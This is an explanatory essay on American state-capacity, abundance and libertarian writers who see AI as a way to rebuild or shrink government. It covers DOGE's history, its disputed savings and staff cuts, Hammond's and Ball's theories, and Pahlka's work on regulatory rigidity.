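# State-capacity, abundance and libertarian writers on AI as a tool to rebuild or shrink government

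## Who the writers are and what DOGE was

Since about 2015, a loose group of American policy writers has argued that software, and now artificial intelligence (AI), could make the US bureaucracy smaller or faster. Some expect AI to make parts of the state unnecessary because private parties will be able to do the same work more cheaply. Others want the state to keep its functions but perform them in weeks instead of years, with AI helping to remove the rules that slow it down. A fair number hold some of both views. In January 2025, the second Trump administration started the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting and technology effort that borrowed much of the writers' vocabulary. Elon Musk was its first leader.

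These writers share the term "state capacity", meaning a government's ability to achieve the goals it sets itself. A government can be large, well funded and legally empowered and still lack capacity. For example, in December 2020 Congress ordered the Department of Education to simplify the form that American students fill in to get federal grants and loans for college. The department had the authority and Congress had funded the grants, but the department couldn't get the form to work. The form normally opens in October. The new one opened, with faults, at the very end of December 2023, and colleges began to receive applicants' data only in March 2024, so many students spent the spring not knowing what they could afford.

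The abundance agenda is a related programme to remove the rules and procedures that stop government and business from building and delivering things. It overlaps heavily with state capacity, but not completely. For example, a zoning rule that stops a private developer from building flats is a central concern for abundance writers, but it has little to do with whether a government department can run its own software.

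### The writers

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington, has run a project on government efficiency since 2019, well before DOGE existed. Its best-known writer on the subject is Samuel Hammond, who has a theory of how cheap AI could move work from government into private hands. His biography there (2026) lists him as director of AI policy and chief economist. He earlier worked as an economist for the Canadian government and ran social policy at the Niskanen Center, a moderate think tank where he is still a senior fellow. Dan Lips was the foundation's head of policy in late 2024, when its fellows published "An Efficiency Agenda for the Executive Branch" and he and Hammond discussed on its podcast what DOGE might do.

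Dean Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, in 2024 and early 2025. In April 2025 he became a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he worked on the administration's AI Action Plan. He held no post in DOGE. He left the White House in August 2025 and joined the foundation as a senior fellow.

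A second camp cares mostly about how the state runs, including its hiring, purchasing, software and accumulated procedure. Jennifer Pahlka founded Code for America, a non-profit that builds technology for public services, and then worked in the Obama White House, where she helped set up the US Digital Service, the office Trump later turned into DOGE. She wrote *Recoding America* in 2023 and is a senior fellow at Niskanen, where Hammond also works. She also sits on the board of the Recoding America Fund, a six-year venture whose leaders include former staff of both parties. According to FedScoop's *In the Age of DOGE, New Venture Aims War Chest at Government Efficacy*, the fund works on keeping talented staff, freeing them for the right work, buying or building suitable technology, and testing plans as agencies carry them out. Santi Ruiz, also in this camp, is an editor at the Institute for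 Progress, a think tank for science and innovation policy, and runs *Statecraft*, a series of interviews with officials about how they got particular things done.

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, and Derek Thompson, who spent many years at *The Atlantic*, write from the centre-left. Thompson called for an "abundance agenda" in an *Atlantic* essay in January 2022, and their book *Abundance* came out in March 2025, two months after DOGE was set up. They argue to fellow Democrats that the party governs the richest American cities and states and too often fails to build there.

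The libertarians mostly want government to do less, whatever tools it uses. Their outlets include the magazine Reason (2025), the website Econlib and the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. Cato scholars supported DOGE's stated aims, including a smaller workforce, better procurement and using technology to cut costs.

In January 2020, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason, published *What libertarianism has become and will become* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He thought the libertarian movement had hollowed out and its smarter members had drifted towards what he named "state capacity libertarianism". Its adherents give markets their due but hold that capitalism needs a strong state to maintain and extend it. For Cowen, a strong state need not be large. Denmark has high state capacity and is free and secure, but he thinks its government should be smaller. He wrote that many American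 failures come from too much regulation, but many others come from a state that cannot fix traffic congestion, improve schools or run a workable immigration court. Even someone who wants to privatise schooling has a reason to want the state to run schools well, since the present system has to function in the meantime and a better one would be easier to privatise.

In *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, Hammond (2020) recognised the change in his own views. David Henderson, an economist in the older tradition, rejected the diagnosis in an essay that Econlib excerpted that month. He argued that ordinary libertarianism can handle nearly all the problems Cowen listed, and that state capacity is dangerous. The two disagree about whether a government that becomes good at its jobs will limit itself to those jobs. Cowen shared part of this worry, and wrote that rapid increases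 in capacity can be very dangerous, citing the earlier histories of Japan and Germany. He also suggested judging a political philosophy by the mistakes its followers are likely to make. He guessed that his own side's typical mistake would be to endorse a high-speed railway from Los Angeles to San Francisco and then complain that American governments can't build it.

### DOGE from announcement to expiry

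Trump announced DOGE a week after the election, on 12 November 2024 according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Government Efficiency*. He named two leaders, Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, an entrepreneur who had run against him for the Republican nomination. Later that month the two men published their plan in the *Wall Street Journal*. City Journal's *DOGE Achieved More than You Think* (2026) quotes their promise of a "lean team of small-government crusaders". They seem to have prepared differently. David Fahrenthold, who covered DOGE for the *New York Times*, recalled in WBUR's *DOGE didn't save taxpayers $1 trillion, after all* (2026) that Ramaswamy made a show of reading old audit reports on government waste, while Musk's camp looked down on that kind of preparation. Ramaswamy stepped down on 20 January 2025, Trump's first day in office, and went on to run for governor of Ohio.

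Trump signed the founding order the same day. *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025) has the stated purpose of modernising federal technology and software. It contains no savings target and no instruction to cut staff. It also did not create a department in the usual sense, which would have needed an act of Congress. Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, moved it out of the White House budget office, where it had been since 2014, and put it under an administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff. Inside the service he set up a temporary organisation, due to end on 4 July 2026, to carry out an 18-month agenda. He also told every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Agency heads were to choose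 the members in consultation with the DOGE Service, and to give the service "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems as far as the law allowed.

"DOGE" can mean the renamed office, the temporary organisation or the teams in the agencies, and people who argue about when it ended often mean different ones.

A further order in February 2025 also required agencies to review their contracts, grants and property with their DOGE teams and decide what to terminate. Some teams did this by searching for keywords. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, Fahrenthold said, a DOGE recruit from the start-up world searched for terms such as "consulting" and sent the department's leaders a list of hundreds of contracts to cancel. The leaders agreed, but reversed the decision about four hours later, when staff pointed out that the list included cancer research and hospital laundry.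 Such contracts were on the list because the department had long ago filed many ordinary services under "consulting".

Musk announced his departure on 28 May 2025, as his 130 days as a special government employee ran out. In November Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" and was no longer a "centralized entity". He then wrote on X that its principles were "alive and well" and that the agencies, his own office and the White House budget office would carry them on. *Elon Musk once called DOGE 'the chainsaw for bureaucracy'* (Ma 2025) reports both statements. They are compatible because the central team had dispersed, with many of its members in new government jobs, while DOGE's charter still had eight months to run.

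The temporary organisation expired on schedule on 4 July 2026, but the US DOGE Service continued because the order gave it no end date. Bogardus and Waldman (2026), in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*, reported that week that the service was still recruiting engineers and that its acting administrator, Amy Gleason, had described its mission as largely that of the old US Digital Service.

### Targets and savings

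During the 2024 campaign, Musk spoke of cutting $2 trillion from a federal budget of about $7 trillion. He then halved the target to $1 trillion, and by April 2025 he was talking about $150 billion. Jessica Riedl, a budget specialist and former Senate staffer then at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, traced this decline in *The Actual Math Behind DOGE's Cuts*. She told Reason that about 75 percent of federal spending goes to Social Security, the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, defence, veterans and interest on the debt, and that Trump had put nearly all of that spending off limits.

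DOGE's running total of its claimed savings stopped at $215 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the public list behind that figure in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026). The list covers 13,440 contracts, 15,887 grants and 264 leases, with claimed savings of $110 billion, roughly half the total. Some entries are wrong. DOGE counted $1.7 billion for a military health IT contract that nobody ended or reduced, and 108 of the leases were already on their way to termination before DOGE began. GAO could not verify how DOGE calculated 96 percent of the grant savings, and DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

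DOGE repeatedly counted reductions in contract ceilings as savings. Many federal contracts have a ceiling, which, like a credit card limit, sets the most the government can spend. Agencies often spend far less. Fahrenthold described DOGE lowering a ceiling from, say, $2 billion to $1.8 billion and claiming $200 million in savings, though no payment had changed. His team checked the 13 largest claims on the list and found all of them incorrect.

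No outside body has produced a full total for what DOGE saved, and GAO did not attempt one. The best available figures cover contracts and staff separately. *Politico* examined the contract claims made up to the summer of 2025 and, according to Gizmodo, put the real savings near $1.4 billion, against $32.7 billion in claimed savings that it could trace. Chris Edwards, a budget expert at Cato, told The Center Square, a news service, that the staff reductions save an estimated $41 billion or so a year, a little over 2 percent of the federal deficit. That is about $160,000 for each job lost, a believable cost for a federal employee's pay and benefits. The staff estimate is therefore the better guide to the scale of any lasting saving, but it covers reductions across the whole government, including those that DOGE did not bring about. It is also a gross figure. Agencies may hire contractors to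 replace some of the people who left, and Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Thanks to DOGE, Federal Employees Got Paid Billions to Not Work*, reported GAO's finding that the government spent $6.7 billion in 2025 on paid leave for departing workers.

The Cato Institute found that total spending, adjusted for inflation, was about $248 billion higher in the first eleven months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

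### How many people left

Most people quote the personnel office's figure of 317,000 departures in 2025, which Fowler (2025) reported for NPR in *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration's agenda*. Kupor put new hires at about 68,000. Six months later, GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) used more complete data from 22 large agencies and put departures at nearly 378,000 and hires, including temporary staff, at about 127,000.

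The two counts nearly agree once hires are subtracted. Kupor's numbers imply a net loss of 249,000 people, and GAO found one of nearly 256,000, or more than 11 percent of the workforce at those agencies. The net figure is safer to use. The Department of Education shrank by more than 45 percent, while Homeland Security lost only about 1 percent of its staff.

According to The Center Square's account of the GAO data, 83 percent of these people retired or resigned voluntarily, about 129,000 of them through "deferred resignation". In January 2025, the government emailed more than two million workers an offer to stay home on full pay if they agreed to leave later in the year. The email had the same subject line, "Fork in the Road", as a message Musk sent Twitter's staff after he bought the company. Because the leave ran for months, the largest drop in federal employment, more than 150,000 jobs,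 came in October, long after Musk had left.

### What Russell Vought did

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, was also cutting the government in 2025, and accounts of that year often confuse his work with DOGE's. His office, which is part of the White House, prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies spend. He did not work for DOGE, and the order that founded it expressly left his budget functions alone. He also had tools that DOGE lacked, such as asking Congress to cancel spending it had already approved. In the summer of 2025 his office requested about $9 billion in such cuts, mostly to foreign aid and public broadcasting, and Congress passed nearly all of them. According to the Cato Institute, any dip in 2025 spending below official projections coincided with the law that made these cuts.

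During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, Vought tried to lay off staff at several agencies, but the courts blocked him. In the same weeks, the administration announced cuts to transport and energy grants that Trump called "Democrat priorities". Musk had left government four months earlier, so none of this should be attributed to DOGE. The contract, grant and lease terminations of early 2025 can mostly be attributed to it, although the agencies themselves had to carry them out. The deferred resignation scheme is harder to attribute, because the personnel office ran it but Musk had modelled it on his own company.

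Vought was still in his post when DOGE's charter ran out. Four days earlier, he had told a congressional hearing that the administration had "no plans" for a closing report on DOGE.

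## How AI could let government shrink

Hammond argues for a smaller state but criticizes the strategy American libertarians have long favored. They hoped to "starve the beast" by cutting taxes so that a shortage of money would force government to shrink. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *DOGEmaxing* (2025), an essay published eight days after Trump set up DOGE, Hammond argued that cutting taxes and sabotaging services can leave a democracy with more government than before.

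He draws on three ideas from political economy. Wagner's law, named after the German economist Adolph Wagner, holds that public spending takes a growing share of the economy as a country gets richer, because richer people want more from the state. If that is right, the size of government follows what voters ask for, and a tax cut doesn't make them want less. When the government borrows to cover the gap, voters demand more, because they get services now without seeing the full bill. Economists call this fiscal illusion. Sabotage also adds to spending. When an office lacks the resources to do its job, politicians work around it by adding a contractor, a tax credit or another set of rules. The political scientist Steven Teles calls the resulting layers of complicated workarounds "kludgeocracy", and each layer needs its own money and staff.

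Wagner's law describes a trend over decades, so it can't show that any particular cut will backfire. Fiscal illusion depends on borrowing, so a government that cut spending along with taxes would avoid it. Kludgeocracy supports Hammond best, because a broken service leads to workarounds even when the budget balances.

Hammond therefore wants to reverse the order. Government should first use software to improve its core services, and private companies could then take over some of its functions. He calls this "Uber for governance". Competing platforms would supply private governance, in which companies or associations, rather than the state, make rules, monitor behaviour and settle disputes. He proposed something similar in 2015, in his first essay after moving to Washington, and in January 2025 he thought DOGE was finally putting it into practice.

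It isn't obvious why voters would give up a service just after it improved. Someone who can renew a passport online in five minutes has little reason to want a private alternative. Cowen's point that a better system is easier to privatise doesn't explain why anyone would ask for it to be privatised. To explain that, Hammond has to rely on his theory of why governments are the size they are.

### Governments as firms

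He set out that theory in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays that starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. A company could buy each hour of accounting from whoever is cheapest that day, yet most companies employ an accountant. Coase argued that using a market has transaction costs, because the buyer has to find a seller, agree on a price, check the work and enforce the agreement. A firm does a job in-house when that is cheaper than paying these costs.

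Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A private company can build a road, but so many people have an interest in where it goes that bargaining with all of them is impractical. A legislature could in principle create property rights over clean air and let factories buy permission to pollute from the people who breathe it, but it is easier to estimate the harm and tax the factories.

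AI could change that calculation. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, might search, negotiate and check compliance at almost no cost. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They suggest that AI agents could make bargains practical where governments can now offer only coarse, all-or-nothing regulation. As private bargains get cheaper, the case for having a government department do the job weakens.

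However, AI also makes the department cheaper to run. Under Coase's theory, the state should shrink only if the cost of the private arrangement falls further than the cost of the public one, and the theory alone can't predict which will fall further.

The historical evidence that Hammond cites suggests that AI could make government grow. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, when railways and the telegraph reached different parts of the country at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. Where monitoring was difficult, the state had stayed small and relied on networks of people who trusted one another. Unlike the telegraph, AI can do some of a clerk's work, but the study still gives reason to doubt that easier access to information will shrink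 government.

Hammond accepts that AI could either expand government or shrink it. Regulators might write immensely detailed rules and micromanage things they could never see before. Or compliance might become automatic, so that agencies need far fewer people and buildings. Both could happen together, and a government with few employees could still intrude heavily on people's lives by having sensors everywhere.

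On balance, Hammond expected governments to weaken relative to the rest of society, partly because companies adopt AI faster and partly because the US Constitution restrains the state more than it restrains companies. As an example, he imagined a lie detector that is right 99.999 percent of the time. The Fifth Amendment would let a defendant refuse the test. Federal law also bars employers from requiring lie detector tests, but Hammond thought that ban would become unenforceable once the test needed only a secret recording of someone's face, and that the private sector would then do the most intrusive monitoring.

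### What happened to New York's taxis

Hammond's main example of software displacing a regulator is the taxi. His third *AI and Leviathan* essay describes how ride-sharing apps replaced much of the control cities had exercised through taxi licensing with ratings, tracking and automated pricing. The Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, summarized an earlier version of his argument in *Uber forms of governance*, which describes Uber as to some extent a private licensing authority because it controls drivers' access to customers. Unlike a public commission, which has no competitors, Uber can always lose customers to a new rival app.

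According to Hammond, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. Those round numbers probably overstate the speed of the fall, although ride-hailing apps did overtake the city's yellow cabs within a few years. He is further off in concluding that governance of the market moved from a public commission to private platforms. New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission still licenses the drivers and cars that work for Uber, and in 2018 the city capped the number of such cars and set minimum pay for the drivers. Uber took over matching riders with drivers, pricing and everyday quality control, while the commission kept regulating a larger industry.

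Taxis are also an unusually easy case for customer ratings. Passengers know within minutes whether a ride was good, pay for it themselves, and can use another app tomorrow. A diner can't detect a contaminant that causes illness years later, so ratings are a poor substitute for food inspection. Hammond expects AI underwriters to fill this gap by monitoring producers continuously and vouching for their products. This could work, since an insurer that has to pay for harm has a good reason to look for it. But it has to pay only if the law makes the producer liable and a court will enforce the claim.

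Courts are harder to replace. Hammond expects AI judges to settle many commercial disputes through private arbitration, and companies can agree to that in advance when they sign a contract. But in a crime such as burglary, the victim and the offender have no such agreement. Even in a commercial case, the loser may pay only because a public court can force payment.

Welfare benefits fit the Uber model worst. People who need disability payments generally can't buy them, and the money comes from taxpayers. AI might make it much cheaper to decide who qualifies, but taxpayers would still have no choice about paying.

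### The narrow corridor

Hammond thinks a state can be too weak to protect freedom. In *The Narrow Path*, an interview on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he said he was once a "hardcore libertarian" but changed his mind when he learned that property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom had in some cases come from states growing stronger. He now borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives only while the state and society keep each other in balance. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak, and can't protect its citizens if it is too weak itself. His favourite comparison is between Switzerland and Afghanistan, which both have mountains and strong local loyalties, but Swiss decentralisation is built on institutions that work.

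AI strengthens both sides, and Hammond worries about each. His 2023 essays focus on the danger of a state too weak to cope. He forecast that from 2032 to 2035 regulators would suffer something like a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers flood a website with requests until it can't answer real users. AI would make a lawsuit or a filing almost free to produce, while the number of judges and officials stayed about the same. Courts would have to choose which kinds of dispute to hear and push the rest into arbitration. AI accountants would make their clients' taxes so convoluted that the tax authority could audit very few of them.

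Hammond calls this scenario "informed speculation". The mechanism is sound, since anyone with a chatbot can already draft a complaint and courts can't add judges that quickly. But whether it ends in collapse depends on how quickly courts and agencies use the same tools to sort what arrives. Bullock and colleagues call the general problem a "legibility arms race", in which one side uses AI to see what people are doing and the other uses it to hide. They are more hopeful than Hammond about taxes. The US tax authority audits many poor families because their returns are simple enough for its old software to check, and better AI could also check the complicated returns of the rich.

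In Hammond's "techno-feudalist timeline", private governance arrives, and it is grim. By the 2040s Americans who can afford it live in private enclaves with their own checkpoints and networks, and few people venture beyond the city limits without protection. This is hard to reconcile with his hopeful "Uber for governance" unless the order of events matters a great deal. He seems to think it does, because a state that modernises first can choose which functions to give up rather than lose them in a crisis.

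The opposite danger is a state that monitors everything. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them every time. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the US road safety regulator, which in 2022 recalled Tesla's self-driving software because it rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this constantly, and police mostly ignore it. Hammond returned to the subject in February 2026 on *ForeCast*, the podcast of the research group Forethought, discussing why perfect enforcement of existing laws would be "effectively totalitarian".

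His better model is Estonia, which the podcast describes as "government-as-API". An API, or application programming interface, is a standard way for one program to request data or a service from another. Estonians have digital identities and deal with most public offices online, and the offices' databases exchange information through a common system. Private software can plug into such a government, which supports the first half of Hammond's plan, but Estonia offers much less support for the second half because the state built the system and still runs it. Estonia is also a country of about 1.4 million people that started afresh after Soviet rule, while Hammond thinks accumulated procedure is the main thing holding America back.

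### Whether AI can weaken the interest groups

Some of that procedure survives because people make a living from it. Econlib's April 2026 essay *AI vs the Rent Seekers* draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because each member gets a bigger share of the gains and can't so easily leave the work to others. In a stable country such groups accumulate over decades, and each defends rules that benefit it at everyone else's expense. Olson noted that historically only a catastrophe had cleared them away, such as defeat in the Second World War in Germany and Japan.

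The essay asks whether AI could do this peacefully, and uses German tax advisers as its example. Their income depends on a tax code that ordinary people can't follow, so they lobby against simplifying it. If AI can prepare a return for a fraction of the price, the advisers lose the revenue that funds their lobbying, and reform becomes possible.

The essay also argues that this probably won't happen by itself, because the advisers can see the threat coming while they still have money. They might persuade the government to reject any AI-prepared return that a certified professional has not stamped, and cite data privacy or liability as the reason. The author's remedy is to rouse the general public, which is the hardest group to organise according to Olson's theory.

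The essay doesn't consider that taxpayers, too, could lose their reason to complain about the tax code. They want a simpler one because the present code takes up their time and money, but AI could deal with the complexity for them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AGI could make intricate regulation manageable, and predict that the rules may become even more intricate. AI could therefore put tax advisers out of business and still leave the tax code as it was, or make it longer.

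### Orders without loss

Ball's (2025) argument is more about control than private competition. *Where We Are Headed*, an essay from the month before he joined the White House, begins with companies, where a chief executive's order passes through several layers of managers. Some of them misunderstand it, and others ignore it or obey in a way meant to make it fail. He argues that agents would remove much of this problem, because thousands or millions of them could carry out the same instruction at once.

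He then noted that Republicans were advancing the theory of the "unitary executive", which holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. By the end of Trump's term, he wrote, this might be "more possible than anyone ever imagined". The theory concerns legal authority over officials, and agents would remove a practical obstacle to using it. They would not make an unlawful order lawful, but they might make one easier to carry out, since one reason a president's instructions are not carried out is that civil servants refuse to break the law.

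Ball doubted that organisations run this way would be straightforwardly better, and expected them to be more top-heavy and more variable. Hammond, Bullock and Krier are more worried. Their paper describes two possible designs for an automated government. In one, AGI agents fill the separate posts of a traditional bureaucracy, and in the other a single vast system does all the work and copies itself as needed. They warn that, without deliberate safeguards, controllable AGI would concentrate decisions in very few hands, which they consider incompatible with a free society.

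A more basic objection is that officials do much besides carrying out orders. Herbert Simon, who studied public administration before he helped found AI research, and two co-authors pointed to the New Deal's main jobs agency, which was supposed to give the unemployed immediate help and also stimulate the wider economy. The War Production Board had to divide materials between the armed forces and civilians. In both cases, nobody at the top had settled how much of one goal to give up for the other, so officials had to keep making that choice as they worked. The political scientist Charles Lindblom added that most coordination in government comes from officials adjusting to one another, and that central orders are only the visible part.

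If Simon and Lindblom are right, some of what Ball counts as loss is useful correction. Staff at Veterans Affairs interfered with an order from above when they got cancer research and laundry contracts taken off DOGE's list, and an AI agent that did exactly as it was told would have cancelled those contracts.

This also matters for Hammond's theory, which treats bureaucracy mainly as a way to save on transaction costs. AI may well make those costs very small. But even if bargaining becomes easy, two groups that disagree about whether a river should supply farms or protect fish can't start bargaining until someone makes a political decision about who owns the water.

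One could reply that human officials have no correct answer to such questions either, and that they answer inconsistently. Bullock and colleagues make the second point and expect AGI agents to be more predictable, which would help people applying for permits. They also concede that nobody can punish an AI system as one would a person, and that a single model working across many agencies could repeat a bad decision in all of them.

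### How well agents do office work

Ball argues that agents will improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, because developers can train a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. It is easy to check whether an agent retrieved the right record or filled in a simple form correctly, but hard to check how well it balanced the needs of farms against those of fish, because people disagree about what a good result would be. If Ball is right about training, agents should take over much clerical work well before they can take over the judgements that Simon described.

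He was cautious even about the clerical work. He wrote that an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time is still very far from one that never fails, and he expected people to stay on to handle the exceptions. In a large benefits programme, a one percent error rate would give a great many families the wrong payment. He tentatively doubted that mass layoffs would come soon in many industries, and worried more that young people would struggle to find a first job.

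Bullock and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 750 management consultants that found a similar unevenness. Consultants with AI help completed about 12 percent more tasks, and the quality of their work was over 40 percent higher. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, they did worse than consultants without it. The agents of late 2026 are far more capable than the assistant those consultants used, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The finding that people can rely on AI for tasks it does badly is more likely to still hold.

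The same paper describes a tax department's trial of an AI system for detecting fraudulent firms. Inspectors visited the firms it flagged and confirmed that they did not exist. But the department was slow and inconsistent in acting against them because it had no clear procedure for following up on the system's findings.

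## How AI could make government faster

Pahlka and other state-capacity writers think much of American government, like that tax department, would stay slow even with good AI. They want agencies to act faster, whether or not they employ fewer people.

They put much of the blame on rules that legislatures and agencies keep adding and rarely remove. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, a 2026 interview, Pahlka said that federal agencies under Eisenhower regularly reviewed their procedures and cut steps, a practice known as "work simplification" that later fell out of use.

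Pahlka argued in UX Magazine's *Friction is the feature* that auditors add to the problem because they mostly check whether an agency followed procedure. When she worked on unemployment insurance during the pandemic, she saw fraud checks that stopped no fraud but kept genuine claimants from getting their money. Managers were reluctant to drop them because auditors would ask whether staff had done the checks, not whether the checks worked.

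### How a sensible rule hardens

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) explained how this can happen even when the original law is good. She wrote the essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and American democracy.

Her main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act, which covers the security of government software and data. A competent team should choose the controls that suit its project from a list of about 300, but teams routinely have to implement them all. Even a simple website needs signatures from several layers of managers, most of whom can't judge which controls matter. A manager who accepts a shorter list may take the blame if something goes wrong, but nobody gets into trouble for asking for the full one. Any of them can refuse to sign, so the most cautious manager decides. Implementing the full list adds months or even years to a project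 and takes time away from testing, which would do more for security.

Hiring can have the same problem. In 2017, Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, then applied for a job there. A human resources officer didn't recognise the programming tools on his résumé and rejected him. When the team that wanted him objected, he was told to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. The law requires hiring on merit and allows programmers to assess applicants for programming jobs, though many officials believe it forbids this. Cable got the job only after senior people stepped in several times.

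Pahlka expected the same thing to happen to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed agencies to consult the public, study how a system would affect different groups, and let people appeal its decisions or opt out. She found each of these requirements reasonable, but expected every department, agency and bureau to restate them a little more strictly, and some to apply them where they made no sense. For example, the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and it is hard to see how anyone could opt out of that. One health official had already tried to stop certain data programmes from using "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematics.

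The safeguards would also conflict with older ones. Of 25 agencies that had planned equity studies under an earlier order, 21 reported serious data problems, largely because privacy and paperwork laws limit what they can collect. If agencies consulted the public as they do for new regulations, the process could take four years, the average she cites from GAO.

Much of this was a forecast. The budget office softened one line she disliked, making clear that negative public feedback need not stop a project. Trump then revoked the order on his first day back in office, so her prediction never got a proper test. The security and hiring cases are real, but she doesn't estimate how often rules become more rigid in this way. A family that loses its benefits because of a faulty model would also want the right to appeal.

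Pahlka doesn't want to abolish the safeguards. She compares the present approach to perfecting cars' safety features without teaching anyone to drive. At California's unemployment department in 2020, she found that none of the 5,000 staff understood how all its computer systems worked together. Such an office can't tell where AI would help, so it asks its vendors. When congressional staff asked her how to force one agency to perform better, she suggested asking what was holding it back. The agency had almost no freedom over how it spent its money, and the congressional staff agreed that a more flexible fund would help.

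### New Jersey's 7,119 pages

Pahlka often cites New Jersey, where unemployment insurance has 7,119 pages of active regulations. She accepts that the rules won't fit on 20 pages, but in a crisis the programme may have to handle 10 or 20 times its usual number of claims, and she doesn't think anyone can do that with 7,000 pages.

An AI model could start by looking for duplicates and conflicts. Bain and Tsang (2024) suggested this use in an article for RegLab, a Stanford University group that builds AI tools for public agencies. They warned that a model might oversimplify decades of careful legal distinctions.

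AI could also trace each requirement to its source. Officials often obey what Pahlka calls "folk law", rules that everyone believes exist but nobody can find. The IRS still has many fax machines, supposedly because a law requires them. She suspects that a memo from the 1980s asked for secure transmission and that somebody decided this meant fax. A lawyer who can't prove that no such law exists may advise keeping the machines, but a model could quickly search the whole paper trail. Some folk law can be resolved without AI. Pahlka's colleague Marina Nitze once asked a state office why it still made carbon copies, and was told that another agency insisted on them. She went to that agency, where staff said they hated the copies but the first office kept sending them.

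Finally, a model could draft a shorter text, but this is only safe if it reads the existing law correctly. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months on each comparison of the states' unemployment insurance rules. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, used one of these comparisons to test five models, and the best was right about 68 percent of the time. One model correctly read a threshold in Colorado's law as 20 days, then read almost identical wording in the federal law as 20 weeks.

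Those models are now badly out of date. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested a specialised tool from Stanford that gives the model each provision together with its definitions and cross-references. It answered 83 percent of 1,647 yes-or-no questions correctly. The researchers found that many of its apparent mistakes were provisions the government's lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised the score to 92 percent. Commercial tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis scored 58 and 64 percent, though the researchers did not correct those scores in the same way.

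Even on the corrected figures, the Stanford tool missed about 11 percent of the provisions that did exist. That may be good enough for a first survey, but someone who repeals a rule because no other law depends on it needs to be right about that, so a lawyer would still have to check every cut.

Somebody then has to make the cuts. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that AI "can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed". An agency head can withdraw a memo, but changing a regulation usually requires formal notice and a comment period, and changing a statute requires the legislature. New Jersey also can't make all the cuts alone, because unemployment insurance is a joint federal-state scheme and some state rules exist to satisfy federal law. The state has used AI more modestly, to help put benefit information into simpler English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, according to the New Jersey Department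 of Labor's *New Jersey Honored by US Digital Response for Leading AI Solutions* (2025). That should help claimants, but it doesn't change the 7,119 pages.

### Why the pages have defenders

Pahlka once believed that a bad rule would be dropped as soon as someone showed how bad it was. She now thinks there are "constituencies for every dumb thing". For example, unemployment offices put enormous effort into finding out why each claimant left their last job. Pahlka doubts that this does much to get people back to work. But an employer's unemployment tax generally goes up when its former workers claim benefits, so employers have good reason to want the offices to keep checking.

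Contractors also earn money from complicated systems. Pahlka repeated a claim she had not checked, that in one year Georgia paid the consultancy Deloitte more to set up work requirements for Medicaid than it paid out in benefits under the scheme. She called the case an outlier. Some politicians want the paperwork because it keeps people from claiming benefits, which saves money without an announced cut. Pahlka objected that this gives the benefits to whoever copes best with forms, often the people who need them least.

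ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, guessed that governments could fix about 80 percent of such problems before reaching real ideological disagreements. Pahlka liked the number but wouldn't give her own, and said that some people have a stake even in that 80 percent.

### Where governments have tried it

San Francisco has the clearest result so far. In 2025, its city attorney used RegLab's tool to find every report the law requires city staff to write, and the city then passed legislation streamlining more than a third of those requirements. SIEPR's *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape*, a Stanford account from July 2026, describes how the lab then scanned 500 million words of law from all 50 states. In California, reporting requirements grew by 400 percent between 2000 and 2025, and agencies may never have completed 30 percent of the continuing reports. Maryland's agencies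 named 20 percent of theirs as candidates for scrapping or merging. One report took 3,500 staff hours and cost more than $870,000.

The savings in staff time are real, but unread reports are probably the easiest thing to cut, since few people outside government depend on them. The rules on who qualifies for unemployment pay will be much harder to cut.

The scan also tested the claim in Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* that Democratic states are more bureaucratic. These states do have more reporting requirements, but the gap is small compared with the total number. Klein and Thompson say little in the book about using AI inside government.

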